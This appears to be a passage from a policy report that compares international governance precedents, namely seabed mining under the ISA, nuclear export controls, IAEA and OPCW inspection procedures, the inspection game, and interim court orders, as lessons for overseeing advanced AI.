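The United States is not a party to the Convention, though Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes that the country has treated the text as a statement of customary law. Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a stopgap while the Convention was under negotiation. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up mining permits under this law, including for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

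Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes what followed the order. On 21 January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the responsible US agency, issued a rule letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The next day an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Parts of that area overlap with sites where the firm's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold ISA exploration contracts. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the zone.

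NOAA found the application complete in May 2026. It has also certified an exploration application from the same subsidiary, and conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September, as Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports. A decision on whether to certify the larger application was due by mid-December 2026. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) explains that certification means confirming that the company has the money and technology for its plan and that the plan meets the law's requirements. This step comes before the permit decision, although Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) presented it as the permit decision itself.

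After certification, NOAA must still publish a draft environmental statement, take comments and complete a final version before it rules on the permit, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. TMC had expected the process to finish by the end of March 2027. By November 2026 it was promising only that the permit would come before its collection system entered service in the last quarter of 2027.

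*Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes the exploration leases that Washington awarded in November 2026. The ISA has no authority over these leases because they cover US federal waters.

The ISA's members have defended its mandate in principle but done little to enforce it. At their meetings in July 2026 they agreed unanimously that only the ISA may regulate mining in the Area, and they discussed asking for a legal opinion on mining outside the Convention, according to IISD's *complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. They did not finish the Mining Code, and negotiations will resume in March 2027. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) criticises the ISA's Council for extending the exploration contract of a subsidiary of The Metals Company.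 The ISA was meanwhile investigating whether two of the firm's subsidiaries had broken their contracts, and a specialised court for seabed disputes ordered it to follow a fair procedure.

So far the challenge consists of applications and reviews, and no company has started commercial mining in the Area. The ISA's members can also apply some pressure, because the Convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules, and The Metals Company depends on Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, a member state. But the dispute exposes a weakness in agreements that states make while the stakes are low. Most members gave up something that seemed to be worth little. Once nickel and cobalt became strategically important, a state that had never joined could offer a company a way round the ISA. The company had good reason to accept, because it had explored for some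 fifteen years without any rules under which it could apply to mine.

### Rules that followed a shock

Nuclear export controls developed differently. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate the treaty.

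Some suppliers had already been meeting to agree on which exports should require safeguards, but the test made the matter urgent and brought in France, which was outside the treaty at the time. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began to meet in London in 1975. By 1978 their Nuclear Suppliers Group had fifteen members and had published common guidelines. These required buyers to accept safeguards on what they bought and promise not to use it for explosives, and the suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling the most sensitive technology.

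The suppliers had a lot of money at stake. West Germany was selling Brazil a complete set of nuclear plants, and France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. An exporter that refused such a sale alone might lose it to a competitor, and common guidelines reduced that risk. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. They are not a treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors. In 2008 the members made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the Group's creation.

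Iraq prompted the next change. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with a Security Council mandate found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of it at the same complex the IAEA had been inspecting. Safeguards had mostly checked what states declared, so a state could keep its declared material in order while secretly working on a bomb at the same site. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities and extended its controls to equipment with both civilian and military uses. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and more access, including to undeclared places.

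Neither shock was a disaster, since the Indian test killed nobody and Iraq never completed a bomb. In each case governments learned of a gap in a specific rule, and they had an institution or a group of officials ready to close it. The suppliers took about four years and the IAEA about six. The ISA has spent more than 25 years on its Mining Code, though the comparison is unfair to the ISA because fifteen exporters can agree more easily than 171 states.

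### What the powers were willing to give up

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and the examples here fit that pattern. The nearest counterexample may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop several kinds of missile defence. But each could deter the other with offensive missiles instead, so the treaty isn't a clear exception.

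Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that states could ban chemical and biological weapons partly because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons. The chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty does not, which Trager attributes to the belief that chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield.

Preventive oversight is hard to agree on because states insist on inspection when a rival's cheating would matter, which is also when they have the most to hide. Antarctica was an exception because the superpowers cared enough about it to want to check on each other but had nothing there that they needed to conceal.

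The sample is small, and it leaves out technologies that nobody tried to control. It also can't show how many disasters the early agreements prevented. In the table, "rival interest" means how much states or companies wanted what the agreement restrained.

| Case | Date | Harm already seen | Rival interest | Inspection rights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Two cities destroyed | Very high | International ownership of dangerous activities, inspection of the rest | No agreement; arms race |
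| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Minor clashes over territory | Low | Any place, at any time, by other parties | In force |
| International Seabed Authority | Treaty 1982, at work since 1994 | None from commercial mining | Low in 1994, high now | Installations used in the Area | No mining authorised; the United States is considering permits of its own |
| Antarctic mining ban | 1991 | Fuel spill nearby, large oil spill in Alaska | Low to moderate | As under the Antarctic Treaty | In force |
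| Blinding laser ban | 1995 | Accidental eye injuries | Moderate, with substitutes | None | In force; development not banned |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975–78 | Indian test, no deaths | High among exporters | None of its own; buyers accept IAEA safeguards | At work; exception for India in 2008 |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | Secret Iraqi programme, no bomb | High for a few states | Wider access, including undeclared places | In force in most states, but optional |

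## How does an international inspection regime work?

The IAEA and the OPCW both begin with a declaration, a state's formal account of its own sites, materials and activities. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct (what it lists is there) and complete (the state has left nothing out). They check correctness mostly through bookkeeping and measurement. Completeness is much harder to check because inspectors cannot count material they don't know about.

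### A state's nuclear accounts

States without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards under a model agreement from the early 1970s, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints. Its stated aims are "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterring such diversion through the risk of early detection.

The state does most of the counting through a national accounting system, and the IAEA checks the results with its own measurements. The state reports all nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also submits the design of each new plant before nuclear material arrives there, so that the IAEA can decide where to measure.

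The IAEA and the state divide nuclear plants into material balance areas, zones in which the operator measures everything that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator also counts what is physically there and compares it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. The books show 105 kg. If the operator finds 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, since instruments are inexact and some material sticks in pipes and filters. The inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too large to be explained this way.

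Accounting for nuclear material gets harder as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error can reach 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Measuring more often helps, but inspectors at such a plant also need to watch the material directly.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

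The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The last column of the table comes from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which set detection goals for states where the IAEA had not yet ruled out undeclared material. The 2022 edition describes detection time more flexibly, as an estimate for each step on a possible route to a bomb.

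| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
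| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month detection goal is too slow for metal. A state that had prepared everything else could finish the weapon's parts before inspectors were due to notice, though it would still have to assemble them.

The quantities that trigger concern are open to dispute. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes, based on different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the choice of threshold is partly a budget decision.

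Inspectors measure random samples rather than everything, and in 2001 the IAEA designed these samples to give either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion. If a store held 100 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium, a thief could get 8 kg by emptying eight of them. Inspectors who opened 25 at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one empty container, and those who opened three would have about a 22% chance. But the thief could instead take 80 g from every container, and then the inspectors would need accurate scales as well as a large sample.

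Statistical tests also raise false alarms. The IAEA accepted that up to 5% of honest accounts could look suspicious, so an alarm leads to questions before anyone makes an accusation.

### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor a plant between visits. An inspector seals a container after checking its contents, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the contents usually don't need to be measured again. Cameras record whether anyone has moved fuel or opened equipment. The IAEA's glossary lists ways to defeat such checks, including tampering with the devices, falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can counter this borrowing by visiting both plants at once.

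The model agreement provides for three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections mainly check the state's first report and later changes. Routine inspections compare the records with the reports and the material. Special inspections are for cases where the state's information, including its explanations, is inadequate.

During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only the points that the IAEA and the state have agreed on in advance. A special inspection can cover more, but the IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If they disagree, the IAEA's Board of Governors can demand access when it considers the matter essential and urgent. North Korea refused such a demand in 1993.

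The agreement also limits the inspectors' working time. A reactor may receive at most a sixth of a person-year of routine inspection a year. For large plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the limit rises with the square root of the amount of that material. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium may receive 600 person-days of inspection a year, and one with four times as much may receive 1,200.

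Some rules protect commercial secrets. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also ask for a separate material balance area around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the process itself. States may reject individual inspectors, but the Board can consider repeated refusals that obstruct inspections.

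### From a finding to the Security Council

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state where it applies safeguards, and the wording depends on what its inspectors were entitled to check. In 2024 it reported only on "selected facilities" in the five recognised nuclear powers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It covered only the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It normally reports on declared material in states that have only the standard agreement.

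If inspectors find a broken seal, a locked door or a significant quantity missing, they ask the state for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the Director General takes the matter to the Board. Under the model agreement, the Board may act if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", after giving the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. The Board doesn't have to establish that the state has diverted anything, so a state gains little legally by hiding the evidence. The state can take many disputes over the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding.

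The Board votes on whether a state has failed to comply. At least ten of its seats go to members with the most advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects another 22 members, mostly by region. The Board reports a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

To help inspectors find secret programmes like Iraq's, the Additional Protocol requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material. The state must report every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of specialised equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research involves no nuclear material. The IAEA can compare these reports with satellite images, scientific articles and trade records. If the state's declaration omits equipment that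 another country reports selling to it, inspectors can ask the state to explain.

The Protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places where no one has declared nuclear material. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site where they are already working. They may wipe surfaces and collect dust, since work with uranium leaves particles that laboratories can identify years later. The IAEA can ask to take such samples at any location it names. If the state cannot grant access, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the inspectors' needs at a nearby location or by other means.

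Inspectors may check selected places at mines and nuclear sites for undeclared material, but at many other locations they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. The state may also restrict what they see to protect secrets.

When the IAEA has evaluated all its information about a state and found no sign of diversion or undeclared work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. After drawing this conclusion, the IAEA can reduce routine inspections at some plants, which rewards the state for being open. But the conclusion is a judgement based on finding no signs of secret work, which doesn't prove that there is none.

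### Inspecting the chemical industry

The ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, inks and pesticides, and the world's factories make far too much of them for inspectors to count by the kilogram. The OPCW therefore has separate rules for chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and for other chemical plants.

Schedule 1 consists of chemical weapons such as sarin and some of their closest ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a choking gas in the First World War and now a raw material for plastics. The remaining rules cover large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons.

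Companies report their production to their government, which sends declarations to the OPCW every year. Inspectors normally give 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours at a Schedule 3 or other plant. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and can take samples to check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

The treaty limits how often inspectors visit industrial sites. Each year, the number of inspections a state receives at Schedule 3 and other chemical plants combined cannot exceed three plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 400 of these plants will therefore have at most one in twenty inspected in a year.

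Routine visits also depend on the state's declaration, which can leave out a great deal. Syria declared 26 sites linked to chemical weapons, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

For suspicious places outside the declarations, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides the challenge inspection. Any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. Managed access lets that state protect secrets which have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The treaty sets out the procedure in detail:

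1. The accusing state sends its request and evidence to the OPCW. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority.
2. The Director-General tells the accused state which site the inspectors will visit, at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording vehicles that leave the site. Inspectors later take over the watch on the exits and may search vehicles, though not private cars.
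4. The two sides agree on the boundary of the site. If they can't, the host's version becomes final after a set period.
5. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It can first remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment.
6. Inside, the host and the inspectors negotiate access. The host may limit laboratory tests to finding out whether particular chemicals are present. It may let inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, or allow only one inspector into a room.
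7. If the host withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or place is innocent. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
8. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more. The Executive Council then considers their report and whether the accusing state abused its right.

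The host may hide things from inspectors, but it must then offer another form of proof. Inspectors don't need to know what a machine the host has covered does if a sample from its outlet shows that it isn't making nerve gas. The procedure works less well when the secret is closely related to the suspected violation. The host could also move documents or drums within 108 hours, although chemical traces are harder to remove.

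As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for less formal missions in countries including Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. They can also request clarification under the same article of the treaty, which does not oblige anyone to open a site. France and other members made a joint request of this kind in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

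A state that requests a challenge inspection has to publicly accuse another state, may have to reveal its intelligence, and risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states have tended not to use such procedures against suspects backed by a great power. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but it probably deters fewer with each decade that passes without one.

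Inspections also face practical obstacles. The OPCW reported that by May 2025, 20 of its 193 members had supplied no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not designated a point of entry. It had no record of which radio frequencies inspectors could use in 107 member states. Any of these small gaps could delay a team that is supposed to arrive within hours. Most inspectors must also leave after seven years, so the organisation loses experience, although it has been able to rehire former inspectors since November 2024.

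### Who does the inspecting

In many treaties the parties inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of such arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it to study 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, give the underlying shares, which correspond to these counts:

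| Who inspects | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A body created by the treaty, or an existing one | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

International bodies carry out the inspections in 47% of the multilateral mechanisms and 5% of the bilateral ones. Two governments can arrange visits to each other fairly easily, but a hundred would need thousands of separate arrangements. A common inspectorate avoids this, and its findings are harder for an accused state to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. International inspectors also conduct 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications in the data, and use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors do.

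If the mechanisms were independent of each other, the true multilateral share would probably lie between 32% and 63%, and the bilateral share between 2% and 14%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the roughly tenfold ratio between the two rates rests on only three bilateral cases, and a fourth would lower it to about seven. The figure for challenge verifications is even less certain, with a plausible range of 42% to 87%.

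The mechanisms aren't independent, because one treaty can contain several and negotiators copy from earlier treaties, so the true uncertainty is larger. The analyses also came out of a research sprint in April 2026 that gave participants two days of intensive work. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while the other team counts 33. More importantly, the database only covers what negotiators chose in treaties they managed to conclude, so it can't show which kind of inspector catches more violations.

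### How many sites must inspectors visit?

Inspectors can deter cheating without visiting every site. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, used game theory to study how a limited number of inspections could enforce an arms control agreement. Later researchers developed many versions of this "inspection game". The simplest calculation compares a state's prospects if it cheats with its prospects if it doesn't.

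Suppose the state gets nothing extra from obeying. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains g. If inspectors catch it, it loses L. With an overall chance of detection d, its average result from cheating is

(1 − d) × g − d × L

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means that d must be at least g / (g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 4, the necessary chance of detection is 20%. But inspectors may visit the right site and still miss the violation. If they find it on half of their visits to that site, the overall chance of detection is half the share of sites they visit, so they must visit 40% of the sites to reach 20%.

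| Loss if caught (with g = 1) | Detection needed | Sites to visit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | Not enough sites exist |

If the penalty, L, falls to 1, inspectors must visit every site to deter the state, and below 1 even that won't be enough. A good inspectorate can therefore be ineffective if the penalty is weak or governments hesitate to impose a strong one. Suppose L is 4, but governments act on only half of the violations that inspectors find, and the state otherwise keeps its gain. The inspectors must then visit 80% of sites instead of 40%.

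The limits on chemical inspections look low by this measure. In the country with 400 plants, inspectors visit at most 5% and, if they again find half of the violations, have a 2.5% chance of catching a single cheating plant that year. The penalty would have to be 39 times the gain for routine inspection alone to deter cheating. In practice, it doesn't have to, because the state must also fear defectors, foreign intelligence and accidents.

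The calculation assumes that:

- the state makes one decision, about one site, and cares only about its average result;
- inspectors choose sites at random, and the state can't predict their choice;
- every site gives them the same chance of finding a violation;
- the state knows the odds and the penalty;
- inspectors never accuse an innocent state.

Relaxing these assumptions can help either the inspectors or the state trying to evade them. Inspectors have five chances to catch a secret programme that runs for five years. If each year's inspections are independent, they need to visit only about 9% of sites annually for a 20% chance of catching it in time. They have hardly any opportunity to catch a state that needs only two weeks to convert stolen metal. A government that believes its survival depends on a weapon may put g so high that no realistic penalty would deter it.

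The assumption about random visits matters most, because it holds only if inspectors have a full list of sites. They won't make routine visits to a site that isn't on the list, however many declared sites they inspect. A violation there will go unnoticed unless a satellite image, an informant or a trade record points to the site and the inspectors have the right to go there.

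## Can a court stop a dangerous project in advance?

An international court can order a state to halt a project before anyone has proved that the project is harmful. But the state must have accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the judges must believe that the damage may occur before they finish the case. The second condition makes the order depend on imminence, so a court often cannot halt a project until a late stage.

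### What judges require

A full case at the ICJ usually takes years, so Article 41 of its Statute lets the Court order provisional measures. These apply until judgment and keep either side from destroying what the case is about. States disputed whether such orders were binding until the Court ruled in 2001 that they were. That ruling concerned Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom Arizona had executed in 1999 although the Court had ordered the United States to do what it could to prevent the execution.

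A state that asks for provisional measures now has to satisfy the judges on four points:

1. **Jurisdiction.** A treaty or declaration must appear, at first sight, to give the Court power over the dispute. The judges settle the point properly later.
2. **A plausible right.** The applicant must have at least an arguable claim to the right it wants to protect, and the measure must protect that right. The Court has stated this condition expressly since 2009.
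3. **Irreparable harm.** The applicant must face damage to that right which a later judgment could not put right.
4. **Urgency.** There must be a real and imminent risk that the damage will occur before the final decision.

The ICJ's *Pulp Mills* (2006) order defines urgency as the need to prevent irreparable damage before the Court has had a chance to decide the case. If judgment is four years away, damage expected in three years should qualify. This is less strict than Daniel Webster's test for self-defence, which requires a threat that leaves no time even to deliberate. In practice, the judges have sometimes required the danger to be closer than their definition suggests. A project that might become dangerous in ten years does not qualify even under the Court's definition.

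### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific between 1966 and 1972, and by early 1973 it was planning more tests. Australia sued in May 1973, and the ICJ issued its order in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) six weeks later. The order shows how little a state may need to prove at this stage.

The Court's jurisdiction was doubtful. France had accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1966, but not for disputes over "activities connected with national defence". Australia relied mainly on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France said had lost its force when the League of Nations ended. The judges found that the texts Australia cited appeared to give a possible basis for jurisdiction, and they left the final decision on it for later. France told the Court that it was "manifestly not competent" and sent nobody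 to the hearings. The judges replied that a state cannot prevent an order merely by staying away.

France also contested the evidence of harm, pointing out that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health in any of their reports from 1967 to 1972. The judges considered it enough that the scientific information did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage from fallout. By eight votes to six, they told France to avoid tests that would deposit fallout on Australian territory. They issued a similar order in New Zealand's case on the same day and by the same vote, according to the summary of the ICJ's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*.

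France tested again that summer and in 1974. New Zealand sent frigates to the test zone in protest. France withdrew its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in January 1974, and later that year it announced it would move its tests underground. In December the Court held by nine votes to six that France's public statements legally bound it, and that the case therefore no longer had a purpose. The Court never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

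The lawsuit may have made open-air testing politically harder for France, but France was also under pressure from protests and was preparing underground sites. The order did not stop the tests, though it showed that judges will sometimes act on a possibility of harm, at least when the next explosion may be weeks away.

### Fishing under scientific uncertainty

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, has more freedom to act early. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets it order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights or "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment", and serious harm need not be irreparable. Judge Laing (1999) argued in a separate opinion in *Southern Bluefin Tuna* that the main question under the Convention is whether a measure is appropriate.

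The Tribunal used this freedom in a dispute over southern bluefin tuna. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had agreed on national catch limits but disagreed about how well the stock was recovering. In 1998 Japan began an "experimental fishing programme" that took fish beyond its limit. Japan said it needed the data to assess the stock and that the extra catch posed no further threat. Australia and New Zealand said the programme could endanger the stock's survival.

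In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999), Japan also argued that the dispute was scientific rather than legal, but the judges answered that the parties disagreed about law as well. The judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. But all three countries accepted that the stock was at its lowest level in history, and the judges concluded that the parties should act with "prudence and caution". They did not grant Australia and New Zealand's request for an order that explicitly required the parties to follow the precautionary principle.

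The Tribunal voted 18 to 4 to hold the three countries to their last agreed annual catch limits of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. It voted 20 to 2 to bar experimental fishing by any of them unless the other two agreed or the fish counted towards the national limit. Japan could still do research, so the order restricted it less than a ban would have.

The order lasted less than a year. In August 2000 a separate arbitration panel, which was to decide the main case, found that it had no jurisdiction, as Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case* reported, and revoked the order. The panel thought the order had still helped, because it had suspended the Japanese programme and changed how the parties approached the dispute.

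The Tribunal had no inspectors on the boats or in the fish markets and relied on the parties' own reports. In 2006, reviews of the Japanese market suggested that Japan had been catching more than its limit for years, and the commission that manages the fishery halved Japan's allocation. Therefore, nobody can be sure how closely the fleet kept to the limits in the order.

### A nuclear fuel plant

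Two years after the tuna order, the Tribunal refused to stop a plant that Britain had authorised at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared pollution and accidents during transport, and had asked for an order in November 2001, shortly before the plant was due to start.

In ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001), the judges considered only the short period before a separate arbitration panel could take over, which they expected in early February 2002. Britain had promised that the plant would cause no extra radioactive transport by sea before the summer, and it said that starting the plant was reversible. The judges found too little urgency to order the measures Ireland requested.

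They did order both countries to exchange information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and work out measures against pollution. Each had to report within two weeks. This resembles a small, temporary form of oversight. The two governments had hardly been cooperating and would probably not have arranged it themselves. But the operator could go ahead, and the arbitrators never ruled on the plant's safety. The European Union's highest court held in 2006 that Ireland should have used European courts instead, and Ireland dropped the case.

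### The pulp mills

A 1975 treaty requires Argentina and Uruguay to tell a joint commission about projects that might affect the River Uruguay, which forms part of their border. Uruguay authorised two large pulp mills without following this procedure. In 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to order the suspension of construction, arguing that the matter was urgent because the first mill would open before the Court could give judgment.

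The ICJ refused, by 14 votes to 1, Argentina's request to suspend construction of the pulp mills in Uruguay. It saw no evidence that the mills would pollute the river irreparably. It also found that the threat of pollution was not imminent, since one mill would not open until August 2007 and the other until June 2008. Uruguay had argued that building the mills was different from operating them, and that Argentina could make a new request if the facts changed. The Court expressly left Argentina free to do so.

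The judges told Uruguay that it was building at its own risk, because they might later order it to modify or dismantle the mills. Such a warning can discourage a builder without stopping the work, but only if the builder takes it seriously. One company moved its mill elsewhere. The other finished its plant, which began production in November 2007 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The court gave its judgment almost two and a half years later.

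According to the press release on the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) judgment, the Court held by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate. Uruguay had also been wrong to authorise and build the works before the negotiating period ended. But the Court found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not broken the rules on pollution. It refused to order dismantling and held that the finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina. A government that builds too early can therefore keep its factory if the factory turns out not to pollute.

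The judgment had a more lasting effect on planning. As the Climate Litigation Database notes, the Court said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. But each state decides what its assessment must contain, so a careless assessment may satisfy the rule unless a court looks closely at how the state carried it out.

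| Case | From request to interim ruling | From request to end of case | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Tests | 44 days | 19 months | Tests continued, then moved underground |
| Southern Bluefin Tuna | 28 days | 12 months | Programme suspended while the order lasted |
| MOX Plant | 24 days | No ruling on the plant | Plant opened |
| Pulp Mills | 70 days | Almost 4 years | One mill opened, the other moved |

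Courts can react within weeks but may need years to reach a judgment. A company can train and release several AI models in the time the Pulp Mills case took. If the judges refuse an interim order, the project will often be running before they decide whether it was lawful.

### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Private citizens have also asked courts to prevent a danger to the whole world. The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European organisation for particle physics, collides protons. Before it started in 2008, a few critics argued that it might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same matter.

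Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii in March 2008. They claimed that American agencies had helped build the Large Hadron Collider without the environmental study that US law requires for major federal actions. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found the feared harm speculative and added that an order against the American government would not stop a machine in Europe.

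In August 2008 another group asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order against CERN's member states, relying on the right to life. The court refused within days. A German woman wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to oppose the experiments. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in 2010 because she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. The judges held that the size of the supposed damage did not excuse her from doing so, because otherwise anyone could block research by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

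CERN is largely immune from national courts. The critics therefore had to sue governments that had only partial control, and no court held a full hearing on the physics.

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, asked in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) what a judge should do if such a claim did get a hearing. Judges usually weigh the probability and size of the harm against the burden of an injunction, but this method gives no sensible answer when one side alleges that the experiment could end the world. A judge also cannot check the physics, and nearly every available expert belongs to a profession that wants the experiment to run.

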